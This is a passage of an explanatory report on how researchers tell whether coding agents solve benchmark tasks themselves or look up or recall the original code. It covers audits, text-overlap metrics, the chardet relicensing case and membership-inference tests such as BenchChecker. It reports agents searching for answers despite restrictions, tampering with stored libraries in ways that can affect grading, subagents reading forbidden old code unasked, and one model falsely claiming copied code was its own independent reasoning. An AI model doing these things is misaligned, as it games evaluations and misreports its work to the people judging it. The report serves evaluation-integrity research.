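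Both the audit and the rerun have weaknesses. Jain doesn't report how often the auditor was wrong. The restricted rerun still allowed downloads from package registries, which some ProgramBench agents had used to get source code, so some lookup may have continued. Blocking the web also removes documentation that an agent might legitimately need. Lookup attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

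Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes CursorBench, its own benchmark built from private code, as less exposed to this problem. But the audit is also unflattering to Cursor, whose model lost the most on SWE-Bench Pro.

In one of Cursor's cases, from a related benchmark, an agent working on a jq bug from 2019 tried to reproduce it with the copy of jq already installed on its machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

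*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark by Scale AI and Reflection AI, reports results similar to Cursor's. One frontier model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. Lookup rates vary widely, however. When Claude Opus 5 attempted the revised tasks with the network open, 32 of its 642 runs (about 5%) contacted code hosts, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. The rate in Cursor's audit was 57%, so one study's lookup rate can't be assumed to apply to another.

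Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the revised tasks with the network closed. It evidently didn't need to look anything up, but it may have remembered some of the fixes.

Agents try to look up the original even without network access. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran agents on 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with no network access or later repository history. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks, and some went on to search the wider file system. Gui attributes this habit to training environments in which the answer was available. Dan and colleagues saw some agents tamper with stored copies of libraries when they couldn't fetch a fix. Such changes don't appear in the submitted code but can affect its grade, so the testers now grade every submission in a clean container.

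### Signs of recall in the record

After ruling out lookup, researchers can search the same records for signs of recall. The original project's name is weak evidence, because the agent may have learned it from the help text or the file names. An explicit statement that the agent remembers the project's code is better evidence. An accurate detail that appears nowhere in the task is stronger still. For example, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning which versions of Django had introduced `edit_only`.

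Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, counted how often agents tried to look up the original code and how often they said they remembered it. They mainly studied whether agents copy security flaws from neighboring code. They removed a piece of code from well-known C and C++ projects such as FFmpeg and asked five agents to write it again, with 200 attempts per agent and the network disabled.

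A script searched the agents' commands for attempts to fetch the project's original source. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 50% of its runs and the other agents in at most 3.5%. GPT-6 Astra, from the same company and run in the same tool, never tried. All the attempts failed, so any original code in the submissions came from the surrounding repository or from memory.

To identify recall, two model judges looked for explicit statements that the agent remembered the project's original code. They counted uncertain and failed attempts to remember it, but not remarks that only said the new code matched the original.

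| Agent | Runs with a lookup attempt | Stated recall in messages | Stated recall in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 0% | not readable |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.5% | 0% | not readable |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% | 1% | not readable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% | not readable |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 0% | 64% |

An agent's messages are what it writes for the user, and its reasoning is the working text the model produces beforehand. Only GLM 5.3's reasoning was available. GLM 5.3's messages never mentioned recalling anything, and neither did those of three of the other four agents, but its reasoning contained statements of recall in nearly two thirds of runs. The other agents may have recalled code as often or not at all, and we can't tell which from their messages.

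The 64% measures how often GLM 5.3 tried to remember, and some of those attempts may have produced wrong code or nothing. Sun and colleagues didn't check the remembered code for accuracy, because they couldn't tell which version of the project the model was recalling.

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) looked for accurate details instead of statements. In the study, by the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, agents had to rebuild three AI tools used in biology from either the abstract or the full text of the original paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of all 72 runs and judged whether each showed clear, suggestive or no evidence of recall. Clear evidence meant that the agent had accurately reproduced several non-obvious details. The judge had to disregard the tool's name, standard design choices and anything in the supplied paper or data.

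The judge found clear evidence of recall in 7 runs and suggestive evidence in 17. All 7 clear cases involved ProteinMPNN, a 2022 tool that designs protein sequences and whose code is public. Counting both clear and suggestive cases, the judge flagged 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN runs, against 4 of 24 for RFdiffusion3, a newer public tool. We would expect this pattern from real recall, since older and more widely copied code has had more chances to enter training data.

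Some of the weaker flags are probably false alarms. The third tool's code has never been public, yet the judge flagged three of its runs, all by the same model with the full paper. The judge also flagged more runs when agents had the full paper (14 of 36) than when they had only the abstract (10 of 36), which suggests that it sometimes mistook what an agent had read in the paper for something the agent remembered.

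Besides the scan, Muthupandiyan and colleagues searched the agents' code for sequences of at least 25 tokens that exactly matched the public originals. For ProteinMPNN, Claude Opus 5 with only the abstract had the highest share of matching code, an average of 6.3%, and the judge had flagged all three of those runs. But the judge had also flagged five of the six ProteinMPNN runs by Qwen3.8-2.4T, whose code averaged at most 0.2% overlap. Either that model reproduced remembered details in different wording or the judge was wrong. Even the exact matches don't conclusively prove recall, because the agents could still install packages during the run.

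### Why silence is weak evidence

A record that doesn't mention recall is poor evidence that the agent designed the program itself. Most developers hide their models' reasoning, and a model can write remembered code without labeling it as such. Some records also show little of the work. In ProgramBench, GPT-5.4 issued a median of 17 commands per task and typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step.

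An agent's silence about recall is only weak evidence that it didn't recall code. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that half of all runs involve recall, and that agents mention it in 1% of those runs and never in the others. After a silent run, the chance that the agent recalled code is still 49.7%. If we could read the reasoning, and agents mentioned recall there in 64% of the runs that involved it, silence would lower the chance to about 26%. The 64% comes from GLM 5.3, and no one knows the right figure for other models.

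Instructions can make an agent's silence about the original even less informative. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit in which the security company Endor Labs told agents to rely on their own reasoning and treated any recovery of an existing fix as cheating. An agent under such a rule may have a reason not to mention what it remembers. Endor Labs confirmed 182 cases of cheating, and attributed 137 to recall and 6 to copies of the fix left in the workspace. The strongest evidence for recall was in the submitted code, which included long comments identical to the original's, copied typing errors and official security-flaw identifiers that were not in the task.

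An agent's statements about its sources can also be false. In one of the six workspace cases, Claude Opus 4.8 was repairing Mako, a Python library for page templates, and found a corrected version among the installed packages. It copied the code character for character, including a comment. It then wrote that the installed copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", although the earlier record contained no draft or hypothesis. The auditors would have counted this lookup as synthesis if they had relied on that statement. They caught the lookup because the record also contained the command that displayed the installed code. Recall involves no such command, so a similar claim about remembered code would be much harder to disprove.

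## How much of the agent's code matches the original text?

Once researchers have ruled out lookup, they can test for recall by comparing the text of the agent's program with the original's. The comparison needs only the finished code, so it works even when a developer hides the model's reasoning. It detects recitation well but misses most retrieval, and the result depends heavily on how researchers count matches.

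### Counting shared sequences

For E2E-SWE, Ding and colleagues compare sequences of twelve tokens, which they call windows. The following Python code has 22 tokens, if we ignore line breaks and indentation and treat each quoted word as one token:

```python
for user in users:
    if user["age"] > limit:
        found.append(user["name"])
```

The first window runs from `for` to `limit`. The second starts one token later, at `user`, and ends with the colon after `limit`. Moving along one token at a time gives 11 windows. Ding and colleagues do this for every file in the agent's program and in the reference implementation, then count the windows that occur in both. Containment is this count divided by the number of windows in the agent's code:

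containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

G₁₂ is the collection of windows in the generated code, and R₁₂ is the collection of windows in the reference implementation. Both collections keep duplicates, so a window that occurs five times in the generated code and twice in the reference implementation counts as two matches.

Suppose an agent's program has 1,000 windows, the original has 10,000, and 520 match. The matches make up 52% of the agent's program, which is its containment, but only 5.2% of the original. An agent could reach this score by reciting part of one file from a large project and writing the rest itself. Containment can therefore be high, meaning that much of the agent's code already existed, even when the agent reproduced little of the original.

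Containment also ignores how long the matching passages are, although long matches are stronger evidence of copying. A copied passage of 531 tokens contains 520 twelve-token windows, so it gets the same score as 520 scattered twelve-token matches. An auditor therefore needs to know the length of the longest matches as well as the overall percentage.

### How small edits lower the score

In the example above, the name `user` appears in all 11 windows. If an agent recites these lines but writes `row` instead of `user`, no window matches and containment falls from 100% to zero. The same would happen in a larger program if the agent renamed a variable that appears at least once in every twelve tokens. Few names are that common across a whole program, but renaming several variables can have much the same effect.

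Scattered edits also lower containment quickly, because changing one token can break twelve windows. If an agent copies a long file and changes every 24th token, 96% of the tokens stay the same but containment is only 50%. If it changes every twelfth token, 92% stay the same and containment is zero. Containment of 50% can mean that the agent copied nearly everything, so a low score is weak evidence that it recalled nothing.

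Some tools replace all names with placeholders before comparing, which lets them find the renamed copies that Roy and Cordy call Type II clones. This also makes accidental matches more likely, because unrelated lines can have the same structure.

### Results from E2E-SWE

Ding and colleagues measured containment in one run of each of their 13 models on all 186 tasks:

| Model | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
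|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini (two models) | 30.5% and 31.5% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT (three models) | 14.4% to 22.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 11.1% | 0 | 0 |

Three Claude models account for most of the high scores. Each exceeds 50% on between 13% and 16% of the tasks, while eight of the 13 models never do. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, never exceeds 33%. Ding and colleagues don't explain these differences, which could come from the training data, how often a model saw each project, or later training that affects how readily it recites code.

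Comparing models suggests that the specifications don't force every correct program to resemble the original. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the tasks from the same specifications, but its containment never exceeded 14.4%, even on tasks where a Claude model exceeded 75%. Recitation is therefore the best explanation for the highest Claude scores. The low GPT scores don't show that those agents designed their programs, because they may have remembered the originals and worded them differently.

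Recitation did not guarantee success. Ding and colleagues compared the three Claude models' success rates on tasks with more than 50% containment with their rates on the rest. The rate on the high-containment tasks was 0.6 percentage points lower for Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. A program can consist mostly of recited code and still fail because it lacks functions that the tests require. The agents' programs were generally much smaller than the originals, so they may have left out a lot.

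These differences are too small to affect the leaderboard much. Without its 25 high-overlap tasks, Opus 5's success rate in that run would have been about 1.3 points lower. Opus 4.8's rate would have been 0.7 points lower, and Fable 5's would have been 0.1 points higher.

But the comparison can't show whether memory helped on the high-overlap tasks. The groups are small, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 points in either direction. The tasks may also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent with no memory of the originals would solve 45% of the high-overlap tasks and 67% of the rest. If memory raised that 45% to 67%, the two groups would score the same, even though memory had added 22 points. If the high-overlap tasks were instead easier, the agent could do better on them without any help from memory.

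A fairer comparison would match each high-overlap task with a low-overlap task of similar difficulty. The success rate of models that did not recite, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, could measure difficulty. Ding and colleagues ran every model on every task, so they have the data for this comparison, but they report only the raw differences.

### Rebuilding applications from their interfaces

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a benchmark from Alibaba, found far less overlap. It gives an agent a running application with a graphical interface, and the agent has to build its own version. The benchmark hides the original source code for 200 applications on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows and Android. The paper compares programs written by four models with the originals line by line, after removing comments, standard interface code and common syntax. It pairs identical lines and divides the number of pairs by the number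 of lines in the original.

The median overlap ranged from 0.014% on Ubuntu to 0.088% on Windows, and the highest for any program was 3.2%, on macOS. Containment, the share of the agent's lines that match the original, would be higher because the original is usually much longer than the agent's program. The median program had 16.9% as many lines as its original, so its overlap would have been at most about 17% even if the agent had copied every line. If the program with 3.2% overlap was of this relative size, about 19% of its lines matched. By the same adjustment, about 0.5% or less of the typical program's lines matched.

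*RECREATIONWORLD* concludes that large-scale word-for-word recall is unlikely to explain the agents' scores. The best support comes from reading the programs with the most overlap on each platform. The matches were short calls to standard interfaces, declarations and isolated pieces of application logic, with no wholesale copying.

The comparison would miss code that an agent had remembered and then renamed or restructured, as the paper acknowledges. It would also miss remembered code moved to another framework, and agents often changed frameworks. When the original Ubuntu or macOS application used a web-based framework such as Electron, 75% of the agents' versions switched to the platform's own toolkit. On Android, the task required an older way of describing screens, although 44% of the originals used a newer one. In these cases, an agent could hardly have recited the interface code, even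 if it remembered the original perfectly. Removing comments also discards useful evidence, because identical, distinctively worded comments are among the clearest signs of recitation. Endor Labs relied on them in its audit.

### Reorganizing code and writing tests

The comparison in SWE Atlas, published in May 2026, shows how strongly overlap depends on the task. Raghavendra and colleagues compared successful agents' added lines with the reference solutions not only on the tasks in reorganizing code but also on 90 tasks in which agents write tests for existing code. A score of 1 would mean a complete match:

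| Task and model | Shared added lines | Similarity of the whole change |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganizing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Reorganizing code, GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Writing tests, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Writing tests, GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.14–0.16 |

The ranges cover two tools for running the agents. The last column compares the full text of the two changes, including deleted lines and the unchanged lines around each edit. Two correct changes often have to delete the same old code, which helps explain why these figures are higher.

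The share of GPT-5.4's added lines that matched the reference solution was about four times as high when it reorganized code as when it wrote tests. Recall is unlikely to explain the difference, because the reference solutions for both kinds of task came from public repositories and the model could have memorized either. A simpler explanation is that reorganizing code leaves an agent less freedom. Many lines are moved unchanged, and 64% of these tasks also prescribe the new interface, whereas an agent writing tests chooses its own names, inputs and checks. Much of the 0.35 probably reflects this difference in freedom, so it should not be read as the share of code that GPT-5.4 remembered.

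The agents had internet access, so Raghavendra and colleagues also checked the agents' commands for online lookups. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex searched GitHub's file server for content in 4 of 210 runs. All four runs failed, so none of them entered the comparison.

### How much overlap to expect without recall

An overlap score means little until we know how high it would be for an agent that had never seen the original. Two programs can share text for several reasons:

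- Most programs contain boilerplate, such as import statements and the code that reads command-line options.
- A specification may fix the names of functions and the order of their parameters.
- Programmers tend to write well-known algorithms in similar ways.
- Some programs contain tables of facts, such as which byte stands for which letter, and two correct tables have to agree.

Researchers can estimate this expected overlap with control comparisons. The easiest is to compare the agent's program with unrelated projects in the same language. This measures overlap from boilerplate but misses overlap from text required by the specification or algorithm.

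Independent human implementations of the same specification would account for those sources too. They are hard to find because programmers who build a second version of a well-known tool have often read the first one's code. The two programs also need to be in the same language.

A third control uses tasks whose original programs appeared after the model's training cutoff. The agent can't have memorized those programs, so any overlap must have another cause. This control also captures the effect of the model's own coding habits. However, a new project may contain older public code from the model's training data. Its developers may also have written it with the same model or a similar one, which could make the two programs look alike.

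Suppose, as an invented example, that agents' code overlaps by 3% with unrelated projects and by 10% with originals published after the cutoff, and that independent human versions overlap by 12%. A score of 14% would then be unremarkable, but 60% would need another explanation. None of the three benchmarks reports such a baseline. Its absence matters little for a program with 98% containment but a good deal for one with 33%, the highest figure for Claude Opus 4.6. *RECREATIONWORLD* tries to remove boilerplate before counting, which helps only if its filter recognizes all the boilerplate and doesn't also remove recited code.

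### The rewrite of chardet

The Python library chardet guesses which character encoding a text uses, meaning which bytes stand for which letters. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla. Its current maintainer, Dan Blanchard, describes in *chardet rewrite controversy* how he had Claude rewrite it from an empty repository in five days. The changelog dates the new version, 7.0.0, to 2 March 2026 and credits it to "Dan Blanchard via Claude".

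Blanchard released the new version under a different license, and Pilgrim objected that the maintainers knew the original code too well to call the rewrite independent. Willison (2026) quotes both men in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* and adds that Claude was very likely trained on chardet. Blanchard agreed that he had not used a clean room, a procedure in which one team describes a program and a second team that has never seen its code writes a new one. He argued that he could instead show the rewrite was independent by measuring the finished code.

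He used two plagiarism detectors. JPlag ignores names and layout and compares the sequence of code elements. Copydetect compares fingerprints of the text, file by file. These are some of the results Blanchard published:

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% | 99.94% |
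| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

The 0.04% average is the least informative figure because it depends on the size of both programs. JPlag's maximum measures matches against the smaller program only. Version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated language data, and version 7.0.0 has about 4,000. Even if every part of the new version matched the old one, the average would be only about 3%. The same effect explains why the average between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 is low even though Blanchard had carried the detection code over unchanged. The maximum of 1.30% is better evidence that the rewrite shares little text with its predecessor.

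Copydetect's maximum of 59% overstates the copying because it comes from a three-line file that starts the command-line tool and looks much the same in any Python package.

JPlag found only three matches between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, totaling 47 tokens. One consists of import statements and another sets up command-line options. The third pairs a list of language codes with an unrelated series of variable settings. JPlag ignores names, which makes accidental matches like this more likely.

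Two of the overlaps Copydetect found are more substantial. Both versions count zero bytes to recognize certain encodings, and both contain a table that replaces some encoding names with others. Blanchard argues that anyone solving the problem would arrive at both. This is plausible for the zero bytes, but lookup in the old code may explain the table better. His log shows that Claude's subagents, the helper agents it starts for parts of a job, read the old file `universaldetector.py` and extracted the entries of a table of this kind.

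The log lists every time old code reached Claude during the rewrite. On the first day, Blanchard refused Claude's attempts to open the old repository. He later directed it to a few old files that he had mostly written himself, so it could reuse facts about languages and encodings. Two days after Claude had finished the detection code, the subagents read the 567 lines of `universaldetector.py` without his asking. That reading came too late to influence the detection code, but Claude could still have drawn on what it remembered from training.

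Claude remembered a good deal about the old library. When Blanchard had it describe the library without searching the web or running commands, it explained how the library ruled out encodings with state machines and then compared the remaining ones by character frequency. But it left out several of the detectors, got a confidence formula wrong and invented names for three internal states. This fits a model that could rebuild the old design but not recite the code accurately. Such a model could have taken its logic from chardet and still have scored close to zero on both tools.

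*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) raises a similar objection. A user can easily ask a model to reimplement a program in a different style, and a similarity checker will then classify the result as new. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score low, though most people would agree that it derived from the original. Edits alone can also lower the score. JPlag's average similarity for chardet fell to 36.5% between versions 2.3.0 and 3.0.0, when the developers tidied up naming and added features to the existing code.

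Comparing the designs is more helpful. The old library ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each with its own state and confidence score. Version 7.0.0 sends the text through twelve stages in sequence, and each stage either settles the answer or narrows the list of candidates. Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, finds the low similarity unsurprising given the new design, though he admits he is biased because he had long wanted chardet under another license. An agent that ported one of his own libraries also chose a new design. Claude is unlikely to have simply reworded the old program, since a rewording or translation would probably have kept the parallel detectors.

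Claude may not have devised the new design itself. Blanchard points to other encoding detectors, including Firefox's chardetng and Google's Compact Encoding Detector, that were developed separately from Mozilla's old code. Like the new chardet, they rule out impossible encodings first and then score the rest statistically. He takes this as a sign that the problem leads programmers to similar solutions, but these detectors are also public, so Claude could have learned the approach from them. All the similarity scores he published compare versions of chardet with each other, so they can't be used to detect code from any other source. Running the same tools on chardetng would help little, because it is written in Rust and would share little text with a Python program even if Claude had followed it closely.

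## Did the model see the original in training, and can it reproduce it on request?

A text comparison covers only the finished program. Researchers can also examine the model to find out whether its training data included the original and whether it can still reproduce it. The table lists the four main ways to do this, ordered from weakest to strongest by how much evidence a positive result provides.

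| Check | What researchers need | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare dates | The original's publication date and the model's training cutoff | The model could have seen the program | The model can't have seen this program, but may have seen older code inside it |
| Search training data | The data itself, or a public dataset like it | The code was there to learn | Little, unless the search covers all the data and finds altered copies |
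| Test for membership | Many answers from the model, and an estimate of how it would answer without having seen the project | The training data probably included the project | The model may have seen the project without memorizing the tested parts |
| Ask for the rest of the code | The original text and the model's attempt to continue it | The model has probably memorized that passage | The model may have refused, needed another prompt, or remembered only the logic |

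### Comparing dates

Almost all well-known software is older than current models' training cutoffs, so comparing dates seldom rules out exposure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) compares dates for BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of changes to 140 open-source Python projects. Of its 4,404 distinct requests, only one was newer than the earliest model cutoff examined, and none was newer than the other cutoffs, so the models could have seen nearly all of the benchmark.

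Cutoffs can be uncertain too. If a developer doesn't publish one, *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes it fell three months before the model's release. An error of a few months doesn't matter for jq, but it could for a recent project.

### Searching training data

Most developers of leading models keep their training data secret, so researchers search public datasets instead. The largest for code is The Stack v2, which holds about 7.5 million Python and 8 million Java repositories collected up to September 2023. Wu and colleagues searched it for six benchmarks of bug fixes and found at least 85% of each benchmark's source projects and between 62% and 79% of the fixes. A closed model's training data may well overlap with The Stack v2, but nobody outside the company can check how much. A program's absence from the dataset is weak evidence that Claude never saw it.

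*AgentSeal*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, found the text of the reference fix in some other public repository for 234 tasks (32%). The audit could not date these copies, so some may have appeared after the models' training cutoffs. For 148 tasks (20%), it found hidden test code openly visible in the original change. The benchmark's designers had favored projects with licenses such as the GPL, which may deter companies from training on them, but code also spreads through forks, course projects and other benchmarks.

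Only 12 tasks matched the audit's own index of text resembling training data. A fast but error-prone lookup also marked 76 "source repositories" as probable members of The Stack v2. But according to Cuadron and Gupta, SWE-Bench Pro draws on only 41 repositories, so the 76 are probably tasks.

Even a complete search of the training data for exact copies can miss the source of text that a model reproduces. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained small language models and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still finished about 40% of the passages. In many cases the data still held near-copies or shorter fragments, and some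 passages followed a simple pattern, such as counting. When Liu and colleagues also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the share fell to about 1%.

Most of the remaining knowledge therefore did have a source, but a search for exact copies would have missed it, just as a search for jq's source files would miss a fork with renamed variables.

### Testing for membership

When the training data is secret, researchers can use membership inference, which tests whether a model behaves as if it had seen a text. For example, a model usually assigns a higher probability to a sequence of words it has seen before. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that these tests can't establish what went into a commercial model. To measure how often a test wrongly flags a text as training data, researchers would have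 to see how the same model behaves when trained without that text, and retraining a large model costs too much.

Researchers often use texts from after the training cutoff as a substitute, since the model can't have seen them. But these texts also differ from older ones in other ways. For example, a newer project may call newer versions of its libraries, so the test could be detecting the project's age.

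Zhang and colleagues accept a test of whether a text was in the training data if the owner planted a random marker in the text before publishing it. Suppose a developer picks one of a million possible strings at random and puts it in the code. A model that wasn't trained on that code has at most a ten in a million chance of ranking the string among the ten most probable of the million. Such markers could protect future benchmarks, but they don't help with older programs published without them.

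They also accept long word-for-word reproduction as evidence, because a model would almost never produce the text by chance. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that falls between the two approaches. It samples several continuations of a text's opening and measures how much each overlaps with the real one. Greater overlap suggests that the model saw the text in training, even without an exact match. But the test still requires an estimate of how much overlap a model that hadn't seen the text would produce, and Zhang and colleagues say nobody can make that estimate reliably.

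### How BenchChecker calculates a p-value

Many membership tests need the probability that a model assigned to each word. Closed models often reveal only their text, so Wu and colleagues designed BenchChecker, published in October 2026, to work from text alone. It tests a project in four steps:

1. It finds pieces of code that recur within the project, because models memorize repeated text more readily.
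2. In each piece it picks a word that few other projects contain and that a small language model finds hard to guess from the code before it.
3. It gives the tested model the code up to that word and collects a set of answers. If any answer supplies the exact word, that counts as a hit.
4. It calculates how likely so many hits would be if the project had not been in the training data.

That likelihood is the p-value. For n queries and k hits, the formula is:

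p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

P₀, the default hit probability, is how often the model would get the word right in a project it had never seen. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n.

Suppose a model gets 5 hits in 20 queries. Wu and colleagues found that a P₀ of about 0.08 works best for Python, which means a model that had not seen the project would average 1.6 hits. Getting 5 hits then has a p-value of about 0.018, which is fairly strong evidence that the model saw the project. For Java, where code is more repetitive, the best value was about 0.2. With that value, the same 5 hits give a p-value of 0.37, which is no evidence of exposure. The result depends heavily on the estimated hit rate of an unexposed model, so the objection from Zhang and colleagues applies here too.

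The formula also assumes that the queries are independent, but pieces of one project tend to resemble each other. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicate queries to reduce this problem. They also give more weight to hits on rare, hard-to-guess words, and treat the p-value more as a score than as an exact probability.

The BenchChecker evaluation covered three open models and used The Stack v2 as the record of their training data. That record can't be exact for StarCoder and CodeGen2, which both came out in May 2023, before the dataset's cutoff. For StarCoder2, the project test wrongly flagged 1% of the newer control projects in one comparison and 30% in another. Across the tests, reused code caused 90% of the false alarms. For example, one wrongly flagged project contained standard code for business applications built with Spring, a Java framework. The model hadn't seen that project in training,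 but it had probably seen the code elsewhere.

### New projects with old code

The same reuse weakens the date check. Wu and colleagues ran BenchChecker on 580 projects from RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. All 580 appeared between October and December 2023, with little or no overlap with the stated cutoffs of the three models tested, which included GPT-4o. Depending on the model, 68 to 82 projects had a p-value below 0.05. Wu and colleagues report this as about 15%, but the counts come to 12% to 14%. If the p-values are accurate, chance would explain at most 29 of these projects.

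BenchChecker flagged one project, xuechengzaixian, for all three models. The project combines several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. A benchmark author who relied on the flagged project's creation date would have classified it as unseen.

The models completed lines exactly up to 60% more often in flagged projects than in the others. That is consistent with memorization, but a project full of standard code would also be easier to complete, even if the models had never seen it.

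### What BenchChecker implies for bug-fixing scores

For bug-fixing benchmarks, BenchChecker also looks for each fix in the last version of the project before the model's cutoff. If the fix is there and the project test was positive, Wu and colleagues count the problem as contaminated. This search doesn't involve the model, so it amounts to a more precise date check.

On SWE-bench Verified, the project test was positive for every closed model analyzed. Recalculating the scores without the contaminated problems lowered the top entry in the comparison, an agent called TRAE running the model Doubao-Seed, from 78.8% on all 500 problems to 74.7% on the remaining 174.

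Much of that drop comes from a change in difficulty. Bugs that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the remaining problems. If we weight TRAE's results on the remaining problems to match the original mix, its score is 77.6%, which leaves only about 1 of the 4 points unexplained. The score of the best entry using GPT-4, from 2023, fell from 22.4% to 12.9%, and the same adjustment gives 15.0%. Exposure may well have helped the older model more, although the removed fixes could also have been easier in ways the time estimates don't capture.

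Wu and colleagues emphasize the one-to-four-hour bugs, on which the ten top entries lost more than 20% of their original success rates. But the samples are small. TRAE solved 19 of the 42 such bugs and 9 of the 25 that remained, and solving two more of those 25 would nearly have closed the gap between its two success rates.

### Giving the model the first 40% of a change

In a BOBA-Bench run, an agent receives 20 requests one after another and carries out each on the code it has written so far. Cuadron and Gupta separately tested how much of the original developers' code the models had memorized. They took blocks of lines from the developers' changes, gave a model the first 40% of each and had it write the rest. They counted an answer as near-verbatim if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9, where 1 means identical.

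| Model | Near-verbatim answers | Rate on other old changes | Average difference within projects, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.2% (78 of 407) | 13.8% | +4.0 (−1.7 to +10.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.1% (19 of 126) | 14.5% | +0.6 (−8.5 to +9.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% (38 of 270) | 8.7% | +2.6 (−3.9 to +9.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% (20 of 406) | 3.2% | +1.6 (−0.8 to +4.1) |
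| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% (7 of 407) | 1.7% | −0.1 (−2.1 to +1.7) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7% (3 of 407) | 0.9% | −0.4 (−1.7 to +0.8) |

The other GPT and GLM models scored between 0% and 1.5%. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models did about as well on code written after their training cutoffs, which they can't have memorized, so their few successes are not evidence of memory. The three highest Claude rates are evidence of memory, and Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 blocks exactly.

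A model could score highly because it had seen the benchmark's changes unusually often, perhaps in discussions of them, or because it had memorized the projects in general. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta ran the same test on other pre-cutoff changes from the same projects. They compared the two rates within each project and then averaged the results, so the last column is not simply one rate minus the other. Every interval in the table includes zero, so there is no clear sign that any of these models recalled the benchmark's changes better than other changes from the same projects.

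This comparison doesn't show that the benchmark was new to the models. Nearly all the code in both groups was public before the cutoffs, and a model trained on the whole project could have learned both groups equally well. General memory of the project matters just as much as memory of the benchmark in judging whether an agent recalled its solution.

Claude Opus 5 refused to reproduce source text in about a third of the cases, and its 14.1% rate covers only the cases it answered. Its rate across all cases would be 9% if it could have reproduced none of the refused blocks and 43% if it could have reproduced all of them, so its ranking behind Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 is uncertain.

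A low reproduction rate also depends on how researchers prompt the model. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe models' memory of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 could repeatedly rewrite the instructions and even supply the first words of the tested model's answer. The 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra is how often it continued a block when given the opening, and it might have reproduced more with a different prompt.

### Revealing an issue piece by piece

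A model may recall what a fix did without recalling its text. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for both kinds of recall on SWE-bench Verified, then examined how agents perform when familiar names and layouts change.

Human experts divided each issue description into small pieces and ordered them from general to specific. The model first saw only the problem's identifier and a few pieces, with no access to the project, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer against the hidden material for correct details they had not yet revealed. They then either revealed more of the description or stopped and asked for more concrete details.

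In one Django problem, the rule for valid usernames wrongly accepts a line break at the end. If the experts had mentioned only that usernames were involved, and the model named the right file, that would count as recall of a file or symbol. Explaining that the rule had to reject a final line break would count as recall of the repair logic. Writing the corrected rule would count as recall of the patch or tests, the highest level. The experts marked an answer with none of these details as no valid recall.

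For each of the four models tested (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), more than 65% of the problems showed clear signs of leakage, and for more than 18% the leakage extended to patch or test content.

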